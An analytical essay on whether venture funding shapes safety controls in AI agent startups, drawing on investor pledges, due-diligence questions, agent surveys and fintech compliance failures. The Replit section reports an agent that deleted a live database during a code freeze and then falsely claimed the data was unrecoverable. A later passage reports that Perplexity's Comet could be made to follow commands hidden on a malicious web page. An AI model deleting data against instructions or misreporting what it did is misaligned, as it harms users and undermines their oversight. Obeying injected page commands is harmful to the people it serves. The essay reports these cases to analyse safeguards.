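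Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to would probably make it less safe. His objection is much weaker when applied to an agent's permissions. The invoice startup can't prove that its model will never misread an invoice, but it can show an investor that its payment tool rejects unlisted bank accounts.

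Taneja replied the next day that he supported open-source AI and opposed excessive regulation, and that a company's internal governance was different from a law. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz announced it would donate to members of Congress who shared its views on technology. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) points out that the two camps' financial interests were closer than their argument suggested, and that both were advertising themselves to founders.

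By February 2024 the pledge had grown to more than 100 venture funds and other technology organizations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Signatories were supposed to ask startups for risk forecasts, testing plans and evidence that someone was supervising their AI. Public reports on the pledge seem to end around then. General Catalyst later founded a policy institute, but that doesn't show whether anyone still follows the commitments.

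No public evidence seems to show that signing the pledge changed what any firm invested in. Radical Ventures, which signed, told Hemmadi that it had declined to invest in some startups because of AI safety risks. This is rare direct evidence of selection in favor of safety, although the firm didn't name the startups or say what was wrong with them. But Hemmadi's article appeared two weeks before the pledge launched, so the pledge doesn't explain those decisions. Radical probably signed because it already cared about AI safety.

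Amnesty International's 2023 survey covered 12 firms, including General Catalyst and Insight Partners. Only three of them publicly committed to considering responsible technology when they invested. The survey was too early to detect an effect of the pledge.

A better test would compare the startups that signatories funded before and after signing with those that other investors funded over the same years. Suppose the share of newly funded agent startups that kept a full log rose from 40 to 60 percent among signatories and from 35 to 55 percent among other investors. Customers or new laws would then probably have caused both increases. The test would show an effect of signing only if the share rose more among signatories.

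### The invoice agent on a first call

UT Ventures suggests asking three questions in a 15-minute call before the full review. Can the founder give a live, unscripted demo using the investor's own inputs? What is the company's gross margin on AI revenue? Who are its three largest business customers, and what do they use the product for every day?

Suppose an investor holds due diligence calls with two invoice startups, and only one has an agent with an approval step, a log and narrow permissions. The investor sends both agents a made-up $6,200 invoice from a plumbing company. The agent without these controls prepares the payment in seconds. The other stops because the supplier isn't on its list and the amount is over $5,000.

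The founder can explain why the agent stopped, but that takes up part of a short call. UT Ventures designed the demonstration to catch companies that claim to automate work while people secretly do it. Its examples include a fraud charge involving the startup Nate. An agent that waits for a person might raise the same suspicion. An investor could better test the permission by sending an invoice in a listed supplier's name with a new account number.

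The margin question can also work against the safer startup. At the prices in the earlier example, the invoice startup's gross margin is 70 percent if it has no reviewers of its own and 45 percent if its reviewers check a quarter of the invoices. UT Ventures treats a margin below 50 percent at scale as a red flag that AI infrastructure costs are out of control, but in this example the lower margin comes entirely from the cost of the reviewers.

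The customers' names might help the safer startup a little. If one is a bank, the investor can guess that the bank looked at the agent's controls before buying. The investor could infer much less from three small plumbing firms. Either way, the startup without a log gets through the call at least as easily as its rival.

### The invoice agent in a full review

The full framework has about 80 questions in eight parts. More than 30 come before the one about keeping logs.

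| Stage | What the investor asks about | What a founder without a log can answer |
|---|---|---|
| First call | Live demonstration | The agent works normally |
| First call | Gross margin | 70 percent |
| First call | Three largest customers | Their names and daily use |
| Full review, part 1 | Server logs or usage volumes that support the claimed automation | The AI provider's usage records |
| Full review, part 1 | The error rate in real use, and how the startup measures it | A count of customer complaints |
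| Full review, part 3 | Logs of outputs, errors and corrections, how long the startup keeps them and who can see them | No such logs exist |
| Full review, part 3 | How long it takes to produce the full decision trail for one output | The startup can't produce one |

The question about errors might make an alert investor suspicious, because a startup can't easily count wrong payments without a record of what its agent did. The question about logs should reveal whether that record exists, unless the founder points to ordinary server records and the investor accepts them. The question about a decision trail is harder to evade. The investor could pick one $4,800 payment from March and ask which documents the agent read, which tools it used and who approved the payment. The bank statement would show that the payment happened but not why.

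The missing approval step should come up earlier, in part 2, where UT Ventures asks about safeguards such as human review queues. Part 4 is entirely about agents and starts with which actions the agent can take on its own and which need a person's approval. The answer would also expose the missing permission. Other questions cover hidden instructions that hijack an agent, data leaks, requests the agent doesn't understand, and liability when the agent harms a customer.

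So a full review would find all three gaps, but a missing log isn't one of the framework's 11 red flags. The only flag specific to agents is the lack of a way to reverse their actions. Both invoice startups might get this flag, because neither can easily recall a payment the bank has sent. For this product, the approval step and the supplier list matter more, since they work before the money leaves.

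UT Ventures also treats a staff that leans heavily toward operations or grows faster than revenue as a red flag for hidden manual labor. Hidden labor is a good reason to distrust a founder. But a startup that openly employs reviewers could have the same staffing pattern, and an investor who reads only the summary of red flags might penalize it for having human oversight.

Few startups reach these questions, because venture firms turn down the great majority before formal due diligence, as Gompers and colleagues found. For those that do, time is less of a constraint, since 80 questions at five minutes each take less than seven hours, a small part of the time a typical firm spends checking one company. An individual investor putting $25,000 into a seed round might reasonably stop much sooner.

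### What investors can do after investing

An investor who finds a safety feature missing, such as a log, can make adding it a condition of the deal instead of accepting the gap or walking away. Investors have the most power to demand this just before they pay. For example, they might require the startup to narrow its agent's access before the money arrives. If that takes a week for each of five customers, the engineers could finish in five weeks, well within the 83 days that the average deal took to close in the survey by Gompers and colleagues.

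A log that takes four months to build wouldn't be ready in time. The investor could instead pay $4 million of a $5 million round immediately and the last $1 million when the log works. But if a rival fund offers the full $5 million with no conditions, the founder will probably accept. Investors therefore find it harder to impose such conditions when many funds want to invest in the same company.

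A contract can also contain promises about how the company will behave later. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, a voluntary pledge by 21 investors, mainly guides due diligence, but "where appropriate" the investor can write its commitments into the contract or follow them up through the board. The commitments apply to new deals in which the signatory is the lead investor, the one that negotiates the terms. One commitment is to ensure that companies adequately consider human alternatives to fully automated systems. The invoice startup could meet it by considering an approval step, even if it then decided against one.

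An investor could ask for something more specific, such as a promise to log every payment, keep the records for two years and report mistakes each quarter. But suing over a broken promise would impose legal costs on a company the investor partly owns, so a threat not to join the next funding round might work better.

Board seats offer more regular influence. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024) encourages direct investors to work through the boards of the companies they fund. A director can ask to see the agent's log or a list of failed payments, and can ask again if the answer is poor. But one director out of five can't force a company to build anything, and Axios notes that venture investors usually don't control a company's shares unless they act together.

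Larger investors often negotiate information rights too. These usually cover financial statements and budgets, so an investor might learn of a theft from the accounts without having heard that the permission was missing. Investors may also get a veto over decisions such as selling the company or issuing shares with better rights than their own, but a product change, such as removing the approval step, would not normally need their consent.

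Many seed investors have none of these powers. They often invest through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), a short standard contract that Y Combinator introduced in 2013. The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the startup raises a round at an agreed price. Until then the investor isn't a shareholder. The standard form provides no board seat, vote or regular reports, and has no terms on how the product should work. Investors can negotiate extra rights in a separate letter, but that gives up some of the speed and low legal cost that make a SAFE attractive.

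PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment, advises limited partners to consider a venture fund's investment stage and whether it holds board seats when judging its answers. A fund that puts $200,000 into the invoice startup through a SAFE can recommend a log and offer to help pay for it, but the founder can refuse.

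## Which safety features agent products have

Founders make the final decision about most safety features, and their products' public documentation shows some of the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, is the best-known survey of that documentation. It includes many products from large companies, so it describes the market agent startups compete in better than it describes the startups themselves.

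### What 30 prominent agents document

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates for the index. To qualify, an agent had to be able to use tools at least three times without help and make changes on a computer. It also had to be open to the public, usable without programming and suitable for general-purpose work. Finally, it needed either a lot of public interest or a prominent developer. The 30 that qualified were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

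Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from information that was public at the end of 2025. They looked at the products' interfaces where they could but didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23 percent responded, and the companies behind only four agents gave substantive comments.

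| Feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| **Human oversight** | |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it | 4 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| **Logging** | |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Summarized reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| **Constrained design** | |
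| Documented isolation from other systems | 9 |
| Limited tool permissions in consumer products | 8 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |

Approval steps differ by type of product. Three command-line coding tools ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. On business platforms, the customer usually sets up approvals while configuring the agent. Agents on six of these platforms can then run without human involvement, triggered by events such as a new email.

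The four agents with no documented stop option are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some other business platforms, customers can only stop all agents at once or withdraw an agent from use. A finance department that wants to halt one suspicious batch of invoices might also have to shut down the agent that answers customers' emails.

The logging figures are harder to interpret. The published counts combine traces that appear only while the agent is running with traces that last. Usage monitoring often means only showing customers how much of the service they have used, so a product could lack it and still keep a full log. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't tell whether customers can monitor individual runs.

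Most of the products with documented isolation are coding tools or browser agents. Seven of the 13 business platforms have documented guardrails that the customer can set up but no documented isolation, which leaves much of the protection to the customer.

### Why an empty field doesn't mean a missing feature

The index's most quoted result is that 135 of 240 safety fields, or 56 percent, are empty. The eight fields for each agent are guardrails, isolation, types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark performance, programs for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Only guardrails and isolation concern design that constrains the agent. Approvals, traces and stop buttons are in a separate category. The 56 percent therefore mainly measures how little companies publish about testing. Twenty-five agents have no published internal safety results, and 23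 have no public information about outside testing.

In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. This is a particular problem for application-layer startups. A report on Claude or GPT can't show whether the invoice agent's payment tool rejects an unlisted bank account, because the startup built that tool.

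An empty field often means only that the researchers found no public information. They wrote "none found" in such cases and "none" when they could confirm that a feature didn't exist. A startup that shows its log to customers under a confidentiality agreement would look the same as one with no log. An empty field for known incidents may be a good sign.

Anthropic's Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus, a general-purpose agent from the startup Butterfly Effect, has information in only one. That field may well describe a problem, since Staufer and colleagues list Manus among eight agents with known incidents or security concerns. Claude Code's fields also include an incident, a cyber espionage campaign that used AI.

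The differences in design are clearer among three products that the researchers described in detail:

| | Claude Code | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Coding agent | Browser agent | Business platform |
| Autonomy | L1 to L4 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L3 during setup, L5 when events trigger it |
| Approvals | Before commands and file edits, unless the user turns on automatic approval | None once a task starts | On by default, but triggered agents can run without them |
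| Stopping | At any time | Users can't easily intervene during a task | No documented way to stop one running agent |
| Limits | Can write only in its starting folder and subfolders; optional isolation | Defenses against hidden instructions; no documented isolation | Tool permissions and user roles |

Comet has the fewest documented controls of the three. In 2025, security researchers showed that it could follow commands written on a malicious web page, and that a specially made link could extract data from services connected to Comet. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks but no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

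Breeze has more controls than its safety disclosures might suggest. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* reports that Breeze has a central audit log and, by default, requires approval for tools that change records. But an administrator can let Breeze's sales agent email potential customers on its own. Adversa AI also reports that users can't stop an individual agent, but it cites the AI Agent Index for this, so it doesn't independently confirm the Index's finding.

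### Whether venture backing explains the pattern

The index doesn't show that products from listed companies look better than products from startups, as we would expect if venture funding led companies to leave out safety features or hide their absence. Business platforms have the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66 percent, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat products. Seven of the 13 business platforms come from companies that were already publicly traded, including Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and SAP.

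The gap between business platforms and browser agents is too small to mean much. The university's press release used an earlier version of the data, in which 64 percent of fields were empty for browser agents and 63 percent for business platforms. In both versions, chat products have far fewer empty fields.

Venture-backed companies are also at both ends of the ranking. Only four agents have a system card (a detailed safety report) that covers the agent itself. Three come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised large sums from venture investors, and the fourth comes from Google. The two agents with the least safety information, Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi, come from venture-backed companies too.

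OpenAI and Anthropic aren't typical of these startups, though. They develop their own models and can afford large safety teams, and governments and researchers watch them closely. Judging by the AI Agent Index's list, only about eight of its 30 products come from private companies that aren't mainly model developers: Browser Use, Glean, Manus, n8n, Writer, Zapier and two from Perplexity. Even if four of those eight products and six of the other 22 lacked a log, the difference between 50 and 27 percent could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

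Even those eight are unusually prominent. Replit, Cursor, Lovable, Harvey and Sierra were all candidates, but none of their agents made the final index, which excludes products built for one field. The index would exclude the invoice agent for that reason, however high its developer's valuation.

### A survey of 100 agents

A newer survey, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), includes many of these specialized products. It scored 100 agents in ten categories, such as coding, customer conversations and business processes. The project describes itself as independent and has contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike and the US standards agency NIST. But Adversa AI, which leads it, sells security for AI agents and may benefit if buyers think agents are unsafe.

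Under the Adversa AI scoring rules, each agent received 0 to 3 points for each of five defenses: filtering inputs, isolating the agent, controlling its actions, filtering outputs, and monitoring. A total of 7 out of 15 counts as adequate. Only default settings count, so an approval step that customers have to switch on earns no points. One that users can turn off with one click, or permanently waive for some actions, earns at most one point.

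These scores cover more than oversight, logging and constrained design, so an agent can have all three and still fall short of adequate. For example, the invoice agent might get 2 points for its approval step and narrow permission, 2 for isolation and 1 for a basic log. If it doesn't filter its inputs or outputs, it scores 5, which is below adequate.

Only 11 of the 100 agents had both broad abilities and adequate defenses, while 40 had broad abilities and weak defenses. Thirty-seven percent did well on logging and monitoring but poorly on the four defenses that prevent or limit harm, possibly because logging hardly slows an agent. Neelou and colleagues also found that, apart from monitoring, an agent's defenses had almost no correlation with its company's security certificates, so a SOC 2 report is poor evidence that an agent has an approval step.

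The survey has some evidence that startups' agents are less well defended. About half of the 11 well-defended agents come from established business platforms, which had user roles and audit records long before they added AI. Among agents that AI companies built from scratch, the researchers put the share that were both capable and well defended "close to zero". This estimate is hard to reconcile with the other half of the 11, unless those agents belong to a third group that the survey doesn't describe. The age of the platform could also explain the gap even if investors had no influence, since a startup has no existing permission system to reuse.

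The type of customer is another possible explanation. Coding agents and agents that control a whole computer had the weakest defenses, and individual employees often adopt these products. Neelou said in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) that such products "usually bypass procurement gates", whereas companies review large business systems before buying them. Those business systems score well here but have many empty fields in the AI Agent Index. The two results are compatible because a company can build good permissions for its customers and publish nothing about how it tested them.

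Disclosure affects the newer survey's scores too, because the team limited the score for any defense without public documentation. Outsiders can verify the evidence for only 17 percent of the credit the team gave. The team also chose products for their importance in the market, and no comparable survey of agents from small startups seems to exist.

### The Replit agent that deleted a database

Replit, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an app with it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the app's live database, according to his July 18 post, which SFist (2025) reproduces.

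The agent then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin later got it back, according to Fortune (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration containing real data and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit lacked several safeguards. It used one database for previews, tests and the live app, so an agent free to experiment could also destroy real records. The code freeze was an instruction to the model that the software did not enforce. The software also didn't require the agent to get Lemkin's approval before deleting the data. Replit did have backups, but the agent's false report kept Lemkin from using them until he tried to restore the data himself.

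Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on July 20. By then the company had started separating the development database from the live one. Masad also announced better tools for restoring data and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause.

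The main fix still seems to be in place. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database. It can still delete a table or column from the development database, and Replit applies that change to the live database when the user publishes the app. A user who publishes without checking for such changes could therefore still lose data.

People disagree about how serious the incident was. The Stack dismissed it as a social media storm because backups existed and Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that they didn't. Neelou and colleagues call the deletion of a database during a freeze, apparently the same case, the clearest real-world loss from a coding agent. The financial damage was probably small, but the same design could have destroyed a customer's only copy of its records if the backups had failed.

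Replit kept raising money after the incident. On September 10, less than eight weeks after Lemkin's post, Replit (2025) announced a $250 million round that valued it at $3 billion, almost three times its 2023 valuation. It also reported that annualized revenue had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year. The announcement included a new agent, which Built In's *Replit Secures $250M to Scale AI Software Platform* (2025) describes as designed for more autonomy. In March 2026, Replit raised another $400 million at a $9 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026).

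This sequence could mean that investors reward growth and autonomy and forgive accidents, or that they were satisfied with the fix. They may also have settled much of the deal before the deletion, because Bloomberg Law's *AI Coding Startup Replit Valued at $3 Billion With New Funding* (2025) mentions earlier reports of talks but not when the talks began. Revenue had grown more than fiftyfold, so even an investor who cared a good deal about database permissions might have bought the shares.

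No public evidence suggests that investors asked for the separate databases. Replit began the work within about two days of a well-known customer's public complaint, so embarrassment and fear of losing other customers are more likely reasons. The speed also suggests that Replit could have started earlier without giving up much growth. A less prominent customer might have received a refund without prompting a redesign, and the public would never have heard about the problem.

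### The study that is missing

Accelerator classes would be a good place to test for selection and influence. Y Combinator's Summer 2026 class had 236 companies. Most of them presumably had yet to raise a large round, and some will fail. But the accelerator has already selected these companies, so a study of them would miss any preference that affects who gets in.

The researchers could score each agent's approvals, logs and permissions from 0 to 3, using Adversa AI's rules for default settings and easy bypasses. They should also test the products, since public documents leave many fields empty. For an invoice agent, they could use the same fake invoice and sample log that an investor might use. Two people should score each product separately, without knowing which startups later raised money.

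After 18 months, the researchers would compare funding among startups that had similar customers, revenue, staff and founders' experience at the start. If investors fund 40 percent of startups without an approval step and 30 percent of those with one, the study would need roughly 350 startups in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Finding those 700 startups would take about three classes the size of Y Combinator's, even if every company sold agents and half of them had approval steps. If the rates were 45 and 25 percent, fewer than 100 startups in each group would be enough.

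The researchers would also score every product again six and twelve months after the round. Suppose 60 percent of both funded and unfunded startups required approvals at the start, and a year later 40 percent of the funded ones and 50 percent of the unfunded ones still did. Since the unfunded group dropped by 10 points, half of the funded group's 20-point drop would probably have happened anyway, and funding could explain the other half. The scorers should note what replaced each approval step, since some startups may have switched to an automated check, as Anthropic did.

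Investor pressure might still not explain those 10 points. A startup with new money can hire engineers and sell to different customers, and either could change the product. The researchers could compare startups whose investors joined the board with startups that raised similar amounts through SAFEs, which give investors no board seat. If approval steps disappeared equally often in both groups, board pressure would be an unlikely cause. Founders in both groups might, however, be designing for the investors they hope to meet next.

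## Venture funding and compliance in financial technology

Venture-backed startups in financial technology (fintech) have stricter legal duties than those building AI agents. US brokers must hold licenses, supervise their staff and keep accurate records of customers' money, so a fintech startup that acts as a broker can't lawfully postpone these controls the way an agent startup can postpone logging. Regulators have published detailed accounts of several fintech startups that failed to meet these duties, and economists have studied where investors put their money.

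### Where fintech investors went

*Fintech Venture Capital* (Cumming and Schwienbacher, 2018) compares fintech deals with other venture deals around the world, before and after the 2008 financial crisis. After the crisis, fintech deals became relatively more common in countries with weaker regulatory enforcement and in those without a major financial center.

Suppose fintech made up 4 percent of venture deals everywhere before the crisis, and afterward rose to 6 percent where enforcement was strict and 9 percent where it was weak. That would fit the finding even if the strict countries still had far more fintech deals in total. Comparing fintech with other venture deals also helps rule out causes that attract all kinds of venture investment, such as low taxes.

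Cumming and Schwienbacher interpret the pattern as regulatory arbitrage, in which companies and their investors go where the rules restrict them least. *Regulation and investment in fintech ventures*, a book chapter on the same pattern, puts more emphasis on the possibility that some rules are too strict. Demand could also play a part, since people in countries without a financial center may already have had worse banks.

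The boom was stronger among small venture firms that had probably seen fewer booms and busts, and the fintech deals were substantially more likely to end in liquidation. Lax enforcement therefore doesn't seem to have made these investments safe, and some funds may have been inexperienced.

The study is about countries, so it can't show whether investors preferred companies with weaker controls, because a fund could back a very careful startup in a lenient country. *Fintech and the Financing of Entrepreneurs* is also a country-level study, comparing first-time venture investments with regulatory choices in 17 jurisdictions. No later study seems to have compared violations at venture-backed financial companies with those at similar companies without venture money.

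### Zenefits and the 52-hour course

Zenefits, founded in 2013, gave small businesses free software for managing staff and earned more than 90 percent of its revenue from health insurance commissions. Its salespeople needed insurance licenses, and California required 52 hours of study before the licensing exam. An online course counted the hours with a timer. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2017), chief executive Parker Conrad wrote a small program that kept the timer running when nobody was studying. About 100 employees received instructions for using it, and managers helped fix it when it broke. The employees still had to pass the exam.

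The program saved surprisingly little money. If all 100 employees had skipped the whole course, they would have saved 5,200 hours, worth $260,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Speed probably mattered more, since each new salesperson could start more than a week earlier.

Investors' influence on Zenefits' growth is unusually well documented. In a 2015 interview published by SaaStr, Conrad recalled a meeting with Lars Dalgaard, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who had just invested. Conrad planned to go from two sales representatives to 20 within the year and from $1 million to $10 million in annualized revenue. Dalgaard asked why he wanted only 20 and told him to have 100. Conrad's team doubled the revenue target to $20 million, and Zenefits had about 95 representatives by the time of the interview. Andreessen Horowitz led the next round in June 2014, and Dalgaard, who had joined the board by then,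 explained the decision to Fortune (2014) in terms of growth.

But Conrad had first shared the timer program in June 2013, about seven months before Zenefits completed its Series A. By the beginning of 2014, Zenefits was also selling insurance in all 50 states without requiring out-of-state licenses. Dalgaard's advice therefore can't have caused the first violations, but it probably led to more of them, because Zenefits hired many more people who needed licenses.

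In May 2015, Zenefits raised about $500 million at a $4.5 billion valuation, in a deal it called Andreessen Horowitz's largest ever. Conrad told Fortune (2015) that the company needed the money to keep up its pace, though he said, "We could always grow slower." According to Insurance Journal's *Startup Zenefits Shows How Hard Hitting Revenue Targets Can Be* (2016), the company's fundraising documents had projected $127 million in annual recurring revenue for 2015, but it reached a little over $60 million.

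Before that round, one investor asked how many employees had lacked licenses, for how long, and what the penalties were. Zenefits replied that it was "above 90% compliance" and might owe $5,000 to $10,000. An accounting firm later checked sales against license records. Zenefits estimated that in California, employees who may have lacked the proper license had sold nearly 2,000 of about 8,000 policies. The investor could have asked to see a small sample of sales checked against license records, much as an investor in the invoice startup could ask to see the log for one payment.

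Zenefits' handbook had required licenses since May 2014, but nothing enforced the rule until June 2015, when the company changed its sales software to stop salespeople from closing deals without the right license. The change came a month after the $500 million round. Like the invoice agent's supplier list, the software blocked the forbidden action. Until December, company policy didn't require out-of-state licenses for account managers, who sold renewals and new policies to existing customers.

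At least 40 state regulators imposed penalties on Zenefits totaling more than $11 million, of which about $3.6 million was suspended. Fortune's *More Trouble For Zenefits Over Unlicensed Insurance Sales* (2017) reports that New York fined the company $1.2 million, partly for weak compliance controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalized Zenefits $450,000 for misleading investors and required co-founder Parker Conrad to pay about $534,000. Neither admitted the findings. The SEC's order describes harm to investors but does not mention customers who lost money or coverage.

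Conrad resigned in February 2016 and later gave up his insurance license in a settlement with California's regulator, according to Word & Brown. By the time of the SEC settlement, he had founded another software startup, Rippling (Insurance Journal, *Insurtech Zenefits, Co-Founder to Pay $1M for Misleading Investors*, 2017). Zenefits replaced its top leadership and hired a chief compliance officer.

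Zenefits' investors agreed to drop their claims in exchange for a larger share of the company, at a new valuation of about $2 billion. That cut the value of Conrad's shares by about $67 million. Investors who had bought in June 2014, at a reported valuation of around $500 million, probably still had large paper gains. The valuation fell both because of the violations and because Zenefits had missed its revenue target by a wide margin.

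### Robinhood's approval bots

Robinhood, a commission-free trading app, grew from about one million accounts in 2016 to about six million in October 2018, according to a complaint by the Massachusetts Securities Division. In December 2017 it began offering options, which are contracts tied to the future price of a share. Inexperienced customers can lose a lot of money on options, and brokers must check that a customer is suited to them before approving the account. *Robinhood's lucrative options-trading platform attracts mounting scrutiny* (Financial Planning) reports that approval could take days at Schwab or E-Trade, whereas Robinhood's customers could start trading almost immediately.

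FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found in 2021 that Robinhood had relied on "option account approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options, with limited oversight by the firm's principals. The bots often accepted inconsistent or illogical answers and approved thousands of customers who didn't meet Robinhood's own criteria or whose accounts showed warning signs.

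Reviewing every application would have been expensive. If a million customers applied and each review took five minutes, the work would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 42 people. The bots could instead have sent reviewers only the applications with contradictory answers. If those made up 3 percent of the total, one person could review them in about 15 months. These numbers are invented, but Robinhood could probably have kept some human oversight this way without giving up much speed.

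*Robinhood's $70 Million FINRA Penalty* (2021), an analysis by the law firm Faegre Drinker, observes that automation let Robinhood grow without the usual spending on staff. Investors who care about margins would like that, but FINRA's announcement doesn't mention investors or growth targets, so the case is better evidence about a fast-growing company than about venture capital.

FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, the largest financial penalty FINRA had imposed up to then. Nearly all the restitution went to customers whom Robinhood had misled (more than $7 million) or who were affected by system outages (more than $5 million). FINRA gave no figure for losses in wrongly approved accounts. It also described a customer who took his own life in June 2020, after Robinhood had shown him an inaccurate negative cash balance.

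Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the charges. In a blog post summarized by Fortune (2021), the company said it had more than tripled its customer support staff since March 2020, to about 2,700 people, and added supervision of options trading. It listed on the Nasdaq a month after the penalty, which gave its early investors a way to sell their shares. In 2025, FINRA found further supervisory failures, including in how Robinhood oversaw paid influencers' posts.

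### Synapse's records

Synapse, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, connected consumer finance apps to the banks that held the apps' customers' money. Its software passed on customers' instructions, and the company had to track how much money each customer had at each bank.

By September 2023, Synapse and one of those banks, Evolve Bank & Trust, knew that Evolve's accounts were short by tens of millions of dollars, according to the *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) from the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance. Each company publicly blamed the other. The next month, Synapse began moving some customers' money from Evolve to other banks, which gave it more balances to track.

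Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. A potential buyer wanted the deficit at Evolve resolved first, but the two companies couldn't agree. In May, Synapse stopped sending Evolve a daily ledger and didn't maintain its access to an online dashboard, and Evolve froze customers' accounts. Thousands of people couldn't reach their money for weeks or months, and some said they couldn't pay for rent or food.

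Synapse's court-appointed bankruptcy trustee first counted $265 million in customer balances but only $180 million at the banks, an $85 million shortfall, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Synapse bankruptcy trustee says $85 million of customer savings is missing*. By December 2024 the banks had returned over $191 million, or 87 percent of the $219 million they then reported having held, according to the trustee's filing published by Cravath (2024). That $219 million was $39 million more than the trustee's first count of the money at the banks. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reports that the trustee later put the shortfall at $65 million to $95 million and lacked the resources to find its exact cause.

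Synapse kept records, but they didn't match the banks' own. An investor who asked only whether it had a log would have missed this. For the invoice agent, the equivalent check is to compare the log with the bank statement every day. The customer should also keep a copy of the log, because Evolve lost access to Synapse's records when it needed them.

The CFPB's penalty against Synapse was $1. According to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, this allowed the agency to compensate victims from its civil penalty fund, which holds penalties from other cases. The agency set aside $46.2 million, about half to three-quarters of the estimated shortfall of $60 million to $90 million. It still hadn't started taking claims when the California DFPI's *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026) came out in May.

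That month, California also fined Yotta, one of the apps, $1 million. Banking Dive interviewed a Yotta customer who had received $1 and was still missing roughly $30,000. Synapse's investors presumably lost most or all of their money too, but they lost no more than they had invested, as critics of limited liability would expect. The CFPB's complaint doesn't discuss what those investors wanted or Synapse's growth targets.

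Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund* (2025) attributes the failure to keep track of balances to the apps and partner banks as well as Synapse. Another partner, Lineage Bank, accepted a consent order from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026).

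### Violations without venture capital

Established lenders break rules too. The Consumer Federation of America's *Payments to Consumers At Risk Memo* (2025) describes a 2023 case in which Toyota Motor Credit illegally kept borrowers from canceling extra products on their car loans. The CFPB ordered the company to pay $48 million to customers and a $12 million penalty, which together are not much less than Robinhood's total. The same memo covers illegal fees at Navy Federal, a credit union. Its members own it, so it has no venture investors or outside shareholders to satisfy.

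Pressure for returns can evidently weaken controls even when it doesn't come from a venture fund. Silicon Valley Bank served many startups but was itself a decades-old, publicly traded bank. In August 2026, a federal judge found that its management had negligently put yield ahead of safety before its 2023 collapse (Williams, 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*).

Investors have also funded companies that promote their compliance. Anchorage Digital, which holds cryptocurrency for institutions, won conditional approval for a federal trust bank charter in January 2021 and used its regulated status to attract customers. That December it raised $350 million at a valuation above $3 billion. Four months later, its federal regulator found that its controls against money laundering fell short, so investors couldn't treat the charter as proof that every control worked.

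Robinhood's investors funded a safety margin when the rules required one. In a 2021 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, Robinhood said it had raised more capital and was holding a significant part of it as regulatory capital. Investors can't easily object to such a reserve if the company would otherwise have to stop trading.

### Arguing from scandals

Zenefits, Robinhood and Synapse attracted attention because something went wrong. Startups that followed the rules left no comparable documents. Suppose 20 of 1,000 venture-backed fintech companies broke important rules, and so did 20 of 1,000 similar companies without venture money. Someone who collected only the first 20 cases could make venture capital look responsible, even though companies without it broke the rules at the same rate.

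The problem can also be larger than scandals suggest, because some violations never become public. Zenefits reported itself to regulators nationwide only after learning that a news story was about to question its licensing. A less closely watched startup might have fixed its records without reporting the violations.

Researchers could use public data to better test how venture funding affects compliance. FINRA's free BrokerCheck database contains brokerage firms' disciplinary records, so they could compare venture-backed brokers with others of similar size, age and customer base. They would need to count violations per customer as well as per firm, since brokers with more customers have more opportunities to harm someone. They would also have to account for regulators watching famous startups more closely.

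Insurance licenses and broker supervision existed before Zenefits and Robinhood did, so regulators could say exactly which duty each company had failed. By contrast, if the invoice startup removes its approval step, it may not break any rule, and regulators may not report on it. Similar shortcuts could therefore be more common among agent startups and harder to count. However, limiting an agent to listed bank accounts may be much easier than licensing hundreds of salespeople across 50 states, so a startup has less to gain from skipping the control.

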